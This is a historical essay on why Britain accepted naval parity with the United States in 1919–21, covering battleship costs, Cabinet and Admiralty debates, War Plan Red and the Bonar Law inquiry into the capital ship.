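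Beatty thought the Admiralty would win the dispute if Churchill and Lord Birkenhead, the Lord Chancellor, kept supporting it, and that the Cabinet would break up if the Admiralty lost. The government put off a final decision, and the Admiralty cut its 1922–23 Estimates by £21 million, excluding pensions and similar charges. A considerable part of that came from the treaty, which Amery estimated in 1923 was saving £15–20 million a year. Geddes had wanted a cut of £21 million in addition to the treaty savings, so the actual reduction was much smaller than he had recommended.

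### The cost of four ships, or eight

Gamble argues that Britain could have paid for new battleships. In 1920 Beatty estimated that four would keep the navy roughly level with the American fleet. They would have cost about £38 million, or £12.7 million a year over three years of building. That annual sum was 15 per cent of the £84 million naval Estimates and less than 1 per cent of a national budget above £1,400 million. The Admiralty could have offset some of the cost by retiring older ships or moving more of them into reserve.

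Four ships were only the first half of the eight the Admiralty asked for. The full programme, which also included a minelayer, work on aircraft carriers and a floating dock, came to £84.5 million. Churchill wanted to go further and start four ships every year for four or five years. The yearly costs below are based on 1920 prices and three years of building for each group of ships.

| Programme | Total cost | Approximate yearly cost | Share of 1920–21 Estimates (£84m) |
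|---|---|---|---|
| Four capital ships | £38m | £12.7m for three years | 15% |
| Admiralty programme with eight capital ships | £84.5m | £21m for four years | 25% |
| Four capital ships started every year | £38m for each year's group | £38m once three groups are under way | 45% |

Four new ships would have given Britain only five of the newest type in 1924–25. Beatty thought nine sufficient, and reaching that number required all eight new ships. Gamble's £12.7 million would therefore have paid only for a start on equality, and the full cost was closer to twice as much.

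Docks would have added to the cost. The new ships were to be 112 feet wide, to make room for hollow compartments along the hull that absorbed the force of a torpedo. No royal dockyard could take a ship wider than 100 feet, and only four private yards could. The £84.5 million already included £400,000 to enlarge a captured German floating dock, but Gamble thinks the navy would have needed more than one.

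Comparing the cost of the ships with the whole national budget also understates the burden, since most of the budget was already committed. For 1921–22 the Treasury expected a surplus of only £80 million and needed all of it to meet debt obligations, according to McDonald. Even that surplus depended on £158.5 million of special receipts, mainly from the sale of war assets, which the government could not expect every year. The government also had more than £1,350 million of short-term debt to keep renewing. Four ships would have taken about a sixth of the surplus each year, and a continuous programme nearly half.

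Still, higher taxes could have covered the smaller sum. Income and property taxes raised £398.8 million in 1921–22, and raising about 3 per cent more from them would have paid for the four ships. The difficulty was much more political than financial, because the Anti-Waste League was winning seats from the coalition.

The total was also uncertain because it depended on what the Americans did next. If Congress answered eight British ships with another programme, Britain would spend £84.5 million and still be behind. Chamberlain warned the Cabinet in November 1920 that a building competition would end all hope of reducing the navy's budget "for an indefinite time". This was probably the Treasury's best argument, because ministers could find the money for a known number of ships but nobody could tell them how many they would need.

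### Was Britain too poor to compete?

Many historians have treated Britain's acceptance of parity as the act of an exhausted country. Gamble traces the view to Raymond Buell, an American who wrote in *The Washington Conference* (1922) that British finances were in "a state of semianarchy" and could not support a new arms race. Harold and Margaret Sprout agreed in *Toward a New Order of Sea Power* (1940) that Britain's weakened economy could not bear unrestricted competition. They added that British building would encourage American supporters of a big navy and so force Britain to spend still more. In 1971 William Braisted wrote that Britain would have needed "a throbbing economy" to match the ships that Congress had authorised.

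Gamble replies that Britain could have competed, though it did not want to. Britain had sold some £550 million of its foreign investments during the war but had made £250 million of new ones, a net loss of £300 million from a stock of about £4,000 million. Its shipbuilders had emerged from the war with better methods, and industrial production in 1920 was worth more than in any previous year. Gamble also notes that much of the early scholarship on the conference was by Americans, who studied American decisions more closely than British ones.

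The slump weakened this case but did not destroy it. VoxEU's *Walking wounded* reports that British exports in the mid-1920s were only about 75 per cent of their 1913 volume, and that unemployment in 1925–29 averaged 30.5 per cent in shipbuilding and 25.5 per cent in iron and steel. Poor trade reduced the government's income, but it also left shipyards and workers idle. Beatty warned in December 1920 that one large armaments works had closed and another had taken a Japanese order. New battleships would have given such firms work, but the Treasury of the time rejected borrowing to reduce unemployment and saw repaying the debt as the way back to prosperity.

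Buell's description of financial anarchy was therefore much too strong, since the government planned a surplus and used it to repay debt. Gamble is right that Britain could have built four ships, and the Cabinet's approval of them in July 1921 shows that ministers thought so too. His calculation is a weaker answer to the Sprouts, who were writing about an unlimited race. The United States had a larger economy and a smaller debt, so British ministers had no reason to think they could outlast it, and the Dominions would not agree to share the cost. Britain could afford to compete for a few years but had little prospect of winning, and each year would have taken money from purposes that mattered more to voters.

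### Lloyd George's coalition and Ireland

Roger Dingman, in *Power in the Pacific* (1976), explains the decision through domestic politics. He argues that in the summer of 1921 Lloyd George put "Ireland over everything" and needed to hold the coalition together until he could reach a settlement with the republicans who had been fighting for independence. A naval conference let him avoid choosing between paying for a large fleet, which would anger the opponents of government waste, and openly abandoning British sea power, which would anger many Conservatives.

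Gamble accepts that Lloyd George's domestic position mattered but doubts that Ireland was the reason for a naval agreement. The government also faced a national coal strike, rising unemployment and the failure of its housing schemes. Gamble adds that the navy was an odd sacrifice to make for political peace, since Dingman himself describes it as deeply rooted in British political life.

The dates are also evidence against Ireland as the main cause. The Cabinet set its £60 million target in August 1919, and Lloyd George sent Lord Grey to Washington that autumn to seek a naval understanding, about two years before the Irish negotiations. Ireland may have made him keener on a conference in 1921, but he already wanted a cheaper navy and an agreement with America.

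The campaign against waste is a better-documented domestic cause. The coalition lost seats because of it, and it helped to end Addison's career in government and led to the Geddes committee, all within a few months of the American invitation. But the demand for economy does not explain why ministers were willing to cut spending on battleships in particular, when earlier governments had raised taxes to build them. Gamble argues that several Cabinet ministers had begun to doubt whether battleships were worth the money.

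## Equality adopted as policy before the conference

Ministers also found it easier to economise on battleships because they did not expect to fight the United States, the one country building a fleet to match Britain's. Between July 1919 and March 1921 they accepted, in stages, that the navy need only equal the American one. They never set out the decision in a single document, and they changed its wording several times.

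### Hankey's advice and Grey's mission

In July 1919 Lloyd George went to his constituency in Wales while the Admiralty and the Treasury argued over the Estimates. Thomas Jones, one of Hankey's assistants, saw a larger question in the dispute: "having squashed Germany are we now going to start building against America?" He thought the admirals clearly had this in mind.

Hankey, who had travelled to Wales with the Prime Minister, dealt with the question in a memorandum of 17 July, which Gamble summarises. He argued that Britain should spend as little on its forces as safety allowed, because it depended on imports and the war had damaged its balance of payments. Of the possible enemies, Germany and Russia might combine, but only in the distant future, and good policy could prevent it. Japan lacked the minerals and factories for a modern war against a great power. That left the United States,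 and Hankey considered war with it "almost unthinkable". Britain could not win such a war, and British policymakers felt no hostility that might start one.

Although Hankey thought war with the United States nearly impossible, he did not want the navy to fall below the American level. Important groups in the United States disliked the British Empire, and he feared that a "truculent, overbearing and anti-British president" might subject Britain to "unbearable pressure". He therefore wanted an equal fleet mainly as protection against bullying.

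Hankey also wanted to save money by persuading the Americans to reduce their navy alongside Britain's. All the naval powers would keep as few ships as possible in commission and immediate reserve, and so need fewer men. Gamble points out that the ships would be laid up, not destroyed, so Britain could quickly recover its lead over any country outside the agreement. In the meantime, Hankey suggested that the government publicly adopt a two-power standard "excluding the United States". He said the real national policy, presumably to keep level with America, "could never be alluded to in public".

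Lloyd George tried persuasion and, through Lord Haldane, a former Cabinet minister, asked Lord Grey, the former Foreign Secretary, to go to Washington as a special envoy. Grey discussed terms with Colonel House, who reported to Wilson that Britain would not build against the United States "no matter how many keels we laid". Britain would stay free to build against any European power, and the Americans could decide their own programme. Grey would go only if the Cabinet reduced the naval Estimates and avoided any mention of rivalry with America. Lloyd George agreed before consulting the Cabinet.

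The Cabinet's decisions of August 1919, which included the Ten Year Rule, met Grey's conditions. They also settled, rather obscurely, how Britain would treat the American fleet. On 12 August Long had asked for a ruling on whether the navy was to be supreme over the United States or over any probable combination of powers. The Cabinet replied only that nobody should alter the pre-war standard without its authority. Long explained to the Admiralty Board that Lloyd George meant this to rule out comparison with the American navy. Grey's instructions stated more clearly that the next year's fleet would rest on a standard that "does not take account of the United States Navy as a possible enemy".

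The Admiralty objected in October that earlier governments had left America out of the two-power standard only because it was far away. The Admiralty had the stronger historical case, since Asquith had never promised to ignore an American fleet that was about to become the strongest in the world.

Grey reached Washington in the autumn, but Wilson was too ill to see him. "The reason for my coming has disappeared," he told Lloyd George. He also could get no assurance about future American naval building. He advised Britain to set an example. Goldstein and Maurer (1994), in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, quote his view that "moderate navy estimates" would encourage the Americans to follow.

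The mission failed, but before sailing Grey had already told House that Britain would not compete, and had asked for nothing definite in return. Gamble notes that his scheme made no provision for continued American building. In practice, ministers found it hard to ignore the American fleet. In November 1919 the Finance Committee insisted that American strength was not the standard for the British navy, but then admitted that rapid American demobilisation "would not be without influence on our own measures" and asked Grey to find out how many ships the United States was keeping.

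### "Not inferior" to any other navy

In October 1919 the Admiralty was still defending Britain's "pre-eminence upon the sea". It warned that without new ships Britain would be the second naval power by the end of 1923. By January 1920 Beatty, the new First Sea Lord, was asking for equality as the minimum. He proposed that Britain either negotiate a limit with the United States or build enough ships to be "at least equal in material strength" to the American navy.

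Long made the policy public on 17 March 1920, when he told the Commons that the navy "should not be inferior in strength to the navy of any other Power". Supporters of British supremacy could read this as a minimum, while supporters of economy could read it as permission to stop at equality. With this wording, Long did not have to contradict either group or name the United States. DesRosiers thinks Long was tacitly accepting parity with America, but that this was a smaller change than it seems, because the earlier standards had applied only to Europe, where Britain was still stronger than any two powers together.

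Brian McKercher, in Goldstein and Maurer's collection, says that the Admiralty kept secret its 1920 admission that "the utmost we can hope for" was a fleet as large as that of any other single power. This is compatible with Long's speech, because the formula was public but MPs did not hear that the Admiralty saw no prospect of anything better.

British leaders did not keep to Long's wording, as the table shows.

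| Date | Speaker or document | Aim for the navy | Position towards the American fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1919 | Grey's instructions | A standard that does not treat the US Navy as a possible enemy | No comparison |
| January 1920 | Beatty | At least equal to the US Navy in material strength | Equality as a minimum |
| March 1920 | Long | Not inferior to any other navy | Equality or better |
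| 7 December 1920 | Lloyd George, in the Finance Committee | Stronger than any other power's fleet | Superiority |
| 8 December 1920 | Cabinet | Adequate for the safety of the Empire and its sea communications | No direct comparison |
| March 1921 | Lee | Sufficient to protect the Empire and its sea communications against any other power | Strength measured by the task |

Lloyd George's version differs from the others. He suggested a public statement to accompany an inquiry into the battleship, and expected the two to satisfy public opinion while the government delayed building. He seems to have thought "stronger than any other" meant the same as the one-power standard. The Cabinet left the phrase out the next day.

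None of these formulas defined "strength". Gamble thinks Long meant the number of capital ships in full commission. But two navies with the same number of battleships may have very different crews, bases and cruisers. Lee's wording was the most useful to Britain because Britain had more trade and territory to protect than the United States. He could accept equal battle fleets and still claim more cruisers. Maurer writes that British leaders in the 1920s did not take equality in battleships to mean equality overall.

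John Ferris, in a 1991 chapter on the one-power standard, distinguished the symbol of sea power from its substance. The distinction helps explain how the British could concede so much without feeling that they had given up sea power. The symbol was the battleship, which was easy to count and in which American officers wanted equality. The substance was the ability to keep trade moving and to stop an enemy's, which also depended on bases, merchant ships and experience. Beatty asked for equality in ships in January 1920, yet during the battleship inquiry a year later he was prepared to resign rather than surrender "supremacy of the sea to America". He evidently thought that a navy could be supreme without having more battleships than its rival.

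In Mahan's view of command of the sea, cruisers could protect trade only behind a strong battle fleet, so battleships were a large part of real naval power as well as a symbol of it. Vice-Admiral Sir Osmond Brock, Beatty's deputy on the naval staff, argued that the relative strength of the battle fleets would decide a war with America. If he was right, Britain gave up real power by accepting equality in battleships, and a lead in cruisers could not fully make up for it.

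Asquith, by now in opposition, objected that the one-power standard invited competition. He thought the navy should be strong enough to meet "any reasonable, calculable risk". Taken literally, the standard required Britain to build more battleships if the American Congress paid for more, even if ministers were certain that the two countries would never fight. The government could avoid this only by abandoning the standard or persuading the Americans to stop building.

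Lee tried public persuasion soon after he became First Lord. Introducing the Estimates in March 1921, he said Britain had never accepted a claim to naval equality and "never would accept save in connection with a great English-speaking nation". This exception conceded equality to the United States. The Estimates provided for starting four capital ships, but Lee denied that they were a response to any other country's programme and hoped for "frank and friendly discussion" with the main naval powers.

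The same month he told a society of naval architects that he had noticed a hint in President Harding's inaugural address, and that if an invitation came from Washington he was ready "to put aside all other business". The minister in charge of the navy had publicly accepted naval equality with the United States and asked for a conference four months before Harding proposed one.

Maurer argues, however, that by the winter of 1920–21 the government had reluctantly decided to compete if it could not get an agreement, and that it never accepted second or third place. The four ships are evidence for his view. Ministers had stopped asking for a stronger fleet than America's, but they would not accept a weaker one.

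### Which enemies could Britain fight?

At a meeting of the Committee of Imperial Defence on 14 December 1920, Lloyd George explained why he ruled out war with America. The full committee had met only once since the armistice, as he had told the Commons eight days earlier (Hansard 1920). He had planned the discussion over dinner with Hankey and Haldane. According to Hankey, they agreed that the committee should decide which enemies Britain was prepared to fight, then how to fight them, and only then what weapons the navy needed. This order suited Lloyd George because the case for new battleships would be much weaker if Britain had no enemy to use them against.

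He ruled out the European navies, which left Japan and the United States. Both were friendly, but they were building against each other, and Britain had to consider how they might use their fleets. Even so, he insisted that Britain could not fight America.

One reason was Canada, which he said had "an indefensible border". The navy might protect Canadian ports and the sea route from Britain, but it could not stop an army crossing the land border. Another reason was American industry. Maurer notes that the Admiralty's own projections showed the United States could stay ahead in an all-out race. Lloyd George told the committee that entering such a race would be "the biggest decision they had taken since 1914" and would create the same tension as the race with Germany.

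His other reason was the war debt. Curzon, Balfour's successor as Foreign Secretary, later told Churchill that if Britain refused to stop building warships, the Americans could ask it to "please at least pay interest, and arrears of interest, on your debt".

The difficulty of defending Canada was the strongest of these arguments, because Britain could not make the border safe however many battleships it built. American industrial strength mattered only if Congress was willing to pay for a naval race, which was doubtful. Britain's debt was a reason to avoid any quarrel with the Americans, because they could demand repayment without threatening war.

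Lloyd George then suggested that the powers might divide the oceans into naval spheres, with Britain's including the Mediterranean, the North Sea and the Indian seas. Churchill objected that "the seas were indivisible". A fleet can move from one ocean to another, so Britain could not be safe in its own waters if another navy was much stronger elsewhere. He argued that Britain must remain the strongest naval power, and he wanted to avoid applying the one-power standard directly to any particular country.

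Of the speakers whose arguments Gamble reports, only Churchill asked for more than equality in sea power. Even Beatty, who was asking for ships, described the Admiralty's aim as equality. Churchill's demand was less ambitious than it sounds, because he wanted the comparison to include manpower and the guns, armour and handling of ships of every class, instead of post-Jutland battleships alone. On that basis, Britain could have called itself the strongest naval power with fewer new battleships than America.

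Bonar Law was willing to accept some risk and suggested a diplomatic solution. Lloyd George quickly agreed, and the committee asked the Foreign Secretary to consult Sir Auckland Geddes, the ambassador in Washington, about the chances of limiting armaments. On 23 December Beatty asked whether the government still held to the one-power standard. Lloyd George said that its policy had not changed, but he would not consider ordering ships until the battleship inquiry was over. Britain therefore had a standard of equality but, for the moment, no approved programme to maintain it, and its need for an agreement with the Americans grew as it put off building.

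### Kinship with America

Some historians, including J. C. Vinson and Michael Fry, give more weight to affection than to fear of American strength. They emphasise the British wish for cooperation between the two countries, an approach often called Atlanticist. British leaders often talked this way. Erik Goldstein, in his chapter of the Goldstein and Maurer volume, quotes a Foreign Office paper of February 1921 that contrasted Japan, an ally with conflicting interests, with America, a friend "united to us by race, tradition, community of interests and ideals". Lloyd George told the Dominion prime ministers that June that instinct as well as reason dictated friendly cooperation with the United States.

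Officials who dealt with the Americans were often less sentimental. Curzon complained that at the end of Wilson's presidency Britain had done practically no business with the United States for ten months. Sir William Tyrrell of the Foreign Office told Colonel House that the American arguments for a big navy reminded him of "the Tirpitz crowd", the supporters of the admiral who had built Germany's fleet. Geddes reported that people around Harding wanted to move the centre of English-speaking power to North America, out of a sense of national destiny rather than hatred. If he was right, the common language made rivalry more likely, since the two countries were competing to lead the same peoples.

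Churchill thought it would be "a ghastly state of affairs" to drift into naval rivalry with the United States. But he also wanted Lloyd George to impress on Harding "our strong determination not to be ousted from our world position". He hoped for American friendship but did not think Britain could rely on it.

Gleason (2012), in *From Associates to Antagonists*, argues that many Atlanticist historians wrote with the alliance of the Second World War in mind and made too little of earlier quarrels. He writes mainly about American policy, but his criticism also applies to accounts of British policy. In November 1918, Lloyd George was promising to spend Britain's last guinea to keep its navy ahead of America's. Kinship between the two countries cannot explain why British policy changed over the next two years, because they were just as closely related before the change. American shipbuilding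 and the state of British finances explain it much better.

Kinship did make the change easier to defend. Lee could present equality as a privilege for one English-speaking nation, and so avoid admitting that any country with enough money could claim it. His wording excluded Japan and let Conservatives who cared about the Empire see the American fleet as belonging to a relative, which was easier to accept than being overtaken by a foreign rival.

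### Plans for an Anglo-American war

Both navies still considered how they would fight a war against each other. The U.S. Navy's *The United States Plans Invasion of Nova Scotia, Canada* traces American planning to a plan that Mahan helped write in 1890, long before the rivalry of 1919. The best-known version was War Plan Red, named after the colour American planners gave Britain. The navy's account dates the first formal version of War Plan Red to the eve of the First World War. Gleason dates the plan's reasoning to 1919, when officials feared that Britain might use its navy to curb American trade, and says the army and navy worked out the details between 1927 and 1930.

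The planners expected a long war centred on Canada. According to the Historical Association's *War Plan Red*, they assumed that Britain would first make arrangements in Europe so that it could concentrate its forces in the Atlantic. According to Gleason, they estimated that within a year Britain and Canada might have 1.29 million men in Canada, supported by 16 battleships, and invade the north-eastern United States. About 25,000 American troops would seize the port of Halifax, Nova Scotia, to keep out British reinforcements, and other troops would cross the land border. The United States would eventually mobilise 4.6 million men and attack British trade around the world.

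Lloyd George thought Britain could not defend Canada, while American officers feared that Britain would use it as a base to invade the United States. Each side was most aware of its own weaknesses. The American figures tend to support Lloyd George, since the United States expected to raise more than three times as many men as Britain and Canada could field in Canada.

British planning was less formal. The blog essay *anglo american war of 1928* (2012) says that the navy intended to send a battle fleet across the Atlantic but never wrote down a formal plan.

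Historians have often dismissed the American plan as practice for staff officers. Christopher Bell disagreed in a 1997 article in *The International History Review*, according to History News Network, and Gleason also takes the suspicion behind the plan seriously. The plans are still poor evidence that either government expected a war. Officers prepare for many wars that their governments hope to avoid, and the Americans finished War Plan Red years after Britain had accepted parity.

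The plans show that calling war with America "unthinkable" was partly politeness. In 1927 Churchill wrote that it was right, in the interests of peace, to go on using the word, but that "everyone knows that this is not true". Each government was confident that it would not start a war but less sure about the other. Hankey had allowed for the same doubt in 1919 by writing "almost unthinkable". British ministers thought war very unlikely, so they could accept an American fleet as strong as their own, but the remaining risk kept them from accepting a stronger one.

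## The Admiralty's case and the Cabinet's doubts about the battleship

Since October 1919 the Admiralty had offered ministers two ways to keep the fleet equal to America's: an agreement with the United States or new ships. It was willing to accept an agreement, but feared that ministers would neither obtain one nor order ships. Long left new capital ships out of the 1920–21 Estimates, and Gamble thinks this was probably because Britain still had about a year before the question became critical. Britain reached no agreement with the United States in that year.

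### Beatty's request for eight ships

In July 1920 Beatty argued that the *Hood* had set a new standard, as the *Dreadnought* had in 1906, and that the number of post-Jutland ships now mattered much more than the total. He proposed to replace ships completed before the war after fifteen years and post-Jutland ships after twenty. This timetable required four new ships in 1921 and four in 1922, so he could ask for them without openly competing with America.

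Long passed the request to the Cabinet and suggested a confidential, non-binding warning to shipbuilders that orders might follow. In August ministers concluded only that they had made no commitment to spend anything. The Admiralty tried again in November with its forecast for 1924–25. Beatty would accept nine of the newest ships against America's twelve, so he was asking for less than numerical equality in the ships he considered most important.

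He also worried that Britain was losing the ability to build battleships. Armour plate and heavy guns needed special factories and skilled workers, who had little to do when the navy ordered nothing. The closed works he mentioned in December 1920 was Armstrong's factory at Openshaw, near Manchester, and the Japanese order was a Vickers contract for 7,600 tons of armour. In 1919 Sir Eustace Tennyson D'Eyncourt, the navy's chief designer, had recommended that the navy build at least one new ship of each type every year to keep its designers and craftsmen. In February 1921 Martin Archer-Shee, a Conservative MP, warned that armament firms were disbanding their expert staffs and dismantling factories (Hansard, 1921).

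This was one of Beatty's best arguments, because it meant that ministers could not postpone the ships for two years and then carry on where they had stopped. Later events support him, since Britain had to order armour from Skoda, a Czechoslovak firm, when it rearmed in the 1930s. The shipyards were in less danger, as at least six private building slips were still free for ships of this size in August 1921.

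### The case against the battleship

Beatty made his request at a bad time for the navy's reputation. In February 1919 Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, who had commanded the main British fleet at Jutland, published an account of his decisions. He had kept his distance from the Germans because he feared torpedo attacks by their destroyers, and because the Empire could not survive the loss of his fleet. This defended his tactics reasonably well but weakened the case for battleships, since he had commanded the stronger fleet. That same month Carlyon Bellairs, an MP and former naval officer, published an eleven-point indictment of the Admiralty's conduct of the battle.

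The Admiralty made the dispute worse. It had asked Captain J. E. T. Harper to compile a factual record of Jutland, which he finished in October 1919, a week before Beatty became First Sea Lord. Beatty thought it too critical of the battlecruisers he had led there and ordered changes. Long told Harper to cancel them, and Jellicoe objected to the compromise that followed. Long withheld the record after the publishers of the official war history complained that it would hurt their sales. In November and December 1920, while the Cabinet was considering the eight ships, MPs were demanding to know why the record had been withheld.

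Gamble believes the quarrel helped turn ministers against the battleship. It certainly gave them reason to distrust the Admiralty's account of the war, especially Beatty's. But whether Jellicoe had been too cautious in 1916 had little bearing on what kind of ship Britain should build in 1921.

The German submarine campaign of 1917 raised a more serious objection. In December 1920 Rear-Admiral S. S. Hall, a retired officer, reminded readers of *The Times* that Jellicoe himself thought the campaign had brought the British closer to ruin than at any time in 200 years. Hall expected future submarines to have a longer range and carry guns that could sink merchant ships. He wrote that capital ships "can do nothing to assist in the protection of trade" against them. Britain kept a navy largely to protect its food supply, so Hall was challenging the main reason for having battleships.

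Hall's argument was incomplete, however. Germany had relied on submarines partly because the British battle fleet stood between its surface ships and the Atlantic. Without battleships, Britain would have had to protect its merchant ships from cruisers and battlecruisers as well as submarines.

The best-known critic was Admiral Sir Percy Scott, a retired gunnery expert, who had written in 1914 that submarines and aircraft had driven the battleship from the sea. A cable in Papers Past's *Future of the Navy* reports that his views and a letter from Lord Fisher, the creator of the *Dreadnought*, caused a "storm of controversy" in September 1919. In a December 1920 interview, which appears in Papers Past's *Submarine's Supremacy*, Scott said that battleships had spent the war in port and that whole flotillas of destroyers had guarded them whenever they came out. He added that anyone who built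 more battleships would also have to build "nurses" for them.

Scott exaggerated, but he was right that a battleship cost more than its purchase price. Charles Domville-Fife, a former anti-submarine officer, concluded more moderately from the same evidence that battleships would remain but should never sail without destroyers. Magazines and newspapers of all parties took up the debate, among them the Conservative *Spectator*, the Labour *New Statesman* and the Liberal *Manchester Guardian*. *The Spectator* (1921) noted the following February that *The Times* had received enough letters to fill a shilling pamphlet.

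### The Bonar Law inquiry

Lloyd George used the controversy to put off a decision. In early December 1920 he proposed an inquiry into the capital ship, first to the Cabinet's Finance Committee, where the navy had no representative, and the next day to the full Cabinet. Ministers agreed to approve no new ships until the inquiry had finished. Archibald Hurd, the *Daily Telegraph*'s naval correspondent, had suggested a similar idea to Hankey and thought the announcement might lead America and Japan to delay their own programmes. Lloyd George told the Commons about the investigation that month, according to the Hawera & Normanby Star's *British Navy* (1920).

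The Prime Minister, Lloyd George, wanted a hearing on the battleship, but he was not impartial. On 20 December Hankey wrote in his diary that Lloyd George "wants to be able to prove that the Capital Ship is doomed." Hankey disagreed, and the Admiralty's arguments seemed "incontrovertible" to him. Churchill, who mostly agreed with the Admiralty, also wanted a hearing. He suggested that a small subcommittee take evidence because he expected this to make the newspaper critics easier to refute.

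The subcommittee's six members, listed by office in Hansard (1921), were Bonar Law as chairman, Long, Beatty, Churchill, Sir Eric Geddes (Minister of Transport) and Sir Robert Horne (President of the Board of Trade). Gamble thinks the members who wanted to save money had an advantage over the navy's supporters, despite an apparently even balance, because Bonar Law would draft the report and Long was too ill to attend most meetings. But Beatty had a large part in choosing the fourteen witnesses, and he prepared carefully, rehearsing his arguments at night with his secretary.

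#### Submarines and anti-torpedo bulges

Captain Max Horton, who had commanded submarines throughout the war, told the inquiry that the press greatly overstated what submarines could do to a fleet. He said their advocates had little experience of the sea. Beatty pointed out that German submarines had not sunk "a single capital ship in the main fighting fleet" and had not kept the fleet in harbour.

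Geddes, who had been First Lord during the last part of the submarine campaign, was unconvinced. When Rear-Admiral Roger Keyes testified that the navy had overcome the danger, Geddes replied that he was "amazed". He thought the navy had only held the submarines back until May 1918, after which they were becoming more dangerous again.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Beatty and Horton showed that a well-escorted battle fleet could survive submarines, but Geddes was worried about the merchant ships that the fleet existed to protect, and the fleet's survival did not prove that it could secure Britain's food supply.

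Even on whether battleships could survive attack, the Admiralty left out some of its best evidence. Since 1913 D'Eyncourt had been testing bulges, the anti-torpedo compartments that made the new designs so wide. German torpedoes had hit four old cruisers of the same class. The *Hawke*, which had no bulges, sank quickly with great loss of life, but the *Edgar*, *Grafton* and *Endymion*, which had them, all returned to harbour. Yet D'Eyncourt gave the inquiry no oral or written evidence. Gamble suggests that Beatty may have thought the point too obvious to need proof, or may have wanted to avoid questions about the docks that wider ships would need, but no document seems to settle the matter.

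Neither the battleship's designer nor Scott, its most famous critic, appeared before the inquiry. Scott refused an invitation because he suspected that the Admiralty wanted to restrict what he could say in public.

#### Aircraft

Sir Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, cautiously argued that if Britain concentrated on developing aircraft, the capital ship would become "an insurance for which we cannot afford to pay the premiums." Sir Frederick Sykes, a retired major-general, expected all warships to be obsolete soon, perhaps before the navy could finish a new battleship programme. Charles de Bartolomé, a retired rear-admiral and former member of the Admiralty Board, thought the new weapons promising enough to justify postponing the new battleships.

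Rear-Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the Assistant Chief of the Naval Staff, replied that aircraft had to find a fleet at sea and gather in large enough numbers to attack it. He added that those flown from ships could carry only a small load, and that their bombs exploded before piercing the armour. Horne answered that ten or fifteen aircraft with torpedoes could defeat a ship like the *Hood*, and that fighters could protect them on the way.

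Chatfield described the aircraft of 1921 fairly. But Beatty's case depended on the battleship remaining the chief naval weapon for the twenty years or so that a new one would serve, which was much harder to show. A ship begun in 1921 would have served from about 1925 to about 1945. Although the doubters on the committee were wrong about the next ten years, they had good reason to question whether the battleship would remain dominant for twenty. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* in the open sea.

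#### Richmond and the balanced fleet

Rear-Admiral Sir Herbert Richmond, head of the naval college at Greenwich and a historian of naval strategy, was the most useful witness for both sides. In November 1920 Beatty, the First Sea Lord, asked him for arguments in favour of capital ships. Richmond wrote in his diary that this was the wrong way to investigate anything, since one should first find out what was true. He thought that an Admiralty committee which had endorsed the battleship after the war had merely made assertions. In December, without Beatty's knowledge, he gave his views to Hankey to pass to Lloyd George.

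In his evidence Richmond agreed with Beatty that the capital ship was still the basis of sea power and that submarines could not seriously interfere with it in open waters. But he argued that sea power also required cruisers, flotillas of smaller craft and well-placed bases, and that capital ships would be useless if Britain could not afford these as well. He recommended research into new weapons and tactics, and a much smaller type of battleship that Britain could build in larger numbers.

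Richmond's argument was about priorities within a limited budget and did not depend on the battleship being obsolete. It therefore suited ministers who wanted to save money without overruling the navy on a technical matter. Its weakness was the proposal for a smaller battleship, because unless other countries agreed to build smaller ships too, a British captain might have to fight a 43,000-ton American or Japanese ship in a vessel designed to be cheap.

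Bonar Law tested the value of the battle fleet with a hypothetical war against America. Keyes said that he would take the capital ships to Bermuda. Asked whether they could keep the trade route to Canada open, he admitted that they could not always do so, though they might escort a large convoy. "You would lose the war and lose Canada for the time being," Bonar Law said. The exchange weakened the case for building new battleships to fight America, a war ministers already considered close to impossible, but it did not show that Britain could do without them against Japan.

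#### Two reports

The six members divided evenly and in March 1921 produced two reports, which the government printed on facing pages. Bonar Law, Geddes and Horne thought the evidence too weak to show that the capital ship was obsolete. But they doubted that it was wise to build such large and expensive ships at present, and drew particular attention to the evidence of Richmond and Bartolomé. Beatty, Churchill and Long held that the capital ship remained "the material basis of sea-power" and that Britain must start new ones at once to maintain the one-power standard. Churchill complained that Bonar Law had given too much weight to the evidence against the capital ship.

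The six members disagreed less than the two reports suggest. None denied that the battleship was still a useful weapon, but they differed about whether to pay for new ones in 1921. According to Gamble, no witness had offered a credible alternative to a fleet based on capital ships, or challenged the Admiralty's claim that equality with America required at least four more.

### Four ships approved and suspended

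Ministers then gave the Admiralty four ships, half of what it had asked for. Navy General Board dates Lloyd George's decision to allow the first funds to the first two weeks of March. Lee, the new First Lord, presented the ships as overdue replacements for obsolete ones. The Cabinet gave final approval on 20 July 1921. Horne, now Chancellor of the Exchequer, warned his colleagues about the expense, but they agreed that Britain needed the ships to match those being built in America and Japan.

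The Commons debated the proposed ships on 3 August 1921, after Harding had proposed the Washington conference. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1921) reports that Leopold Amery, speaking for the Admiralty, described four improved versions of the *Hood* with 16-inch guns. Their planned width had been reduced since 1920 from 112 feet to 106, and Amery said that they would need no larger docks. He admitted that four ships might leave the navy weaker than another country's for a time, but he thought the risk acceptable while Britain's finances were poor and a conference was about to meet.

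Amery told MPs that nothing in the Bonar Law inquiry had changed the accepted view of the capital ship. This was accurate, but he did not mention that half the inquiry's members had advised against building any capital ships. MPs could not check his account because the government had refused to publish the reports.

Asquith considered the value of capital ships a matter for experts, but he objected to ordering them on the eve of a conference, at a cost he put at nearly £30 million. Rear-Admiral Murray Sueter, a pioneer of naval flying who had recently won Hertford for the Anti-Waste League, said that submarines, aircraft and small craft could defend the coast without capital ships. He expected the Admiralty to want sixteen such ships over four years, for about £100 million, and as much again for bases. A Labour speaker sided with Sueter and Percy Scott. The Dominion observed that most critics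 wanted the government to reduce or postpone the programme, and that fewer thought the battleship was obsolete.

Sueter proposed that Britain suspend the ships and invite the other powers at Washington to do the same. Amery had already argued that there was no point in waiting, because other countries were unlikely to scrap ships they had built or begun, but the Americans offered to scrap such ships three months later. The Admiralty ordered the four ships from private yards in the autumn and suspended the orders in November, within days of the American offer. DesRosiers notes that the ships were still at the design stage. Britain cancelled them under the treaty.

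### Did ministers lose faith in the battleship?

Gamble's main argument is that Britain accepted parity because the Cabinet no longer believed that battleships decided wars at sea. He relies heavily on the government's instructions to its delegation in Washington. Ministers accepted large cuts in capital ships, and a ten-year building holiday that the Admiralty opposed. But they repeatedly asked for the abolition of submarines and refused any limit on the smaller vessels that hunted them. Gamble concludes that ministers did not think capital ships could protect merchant shipping from submarines.

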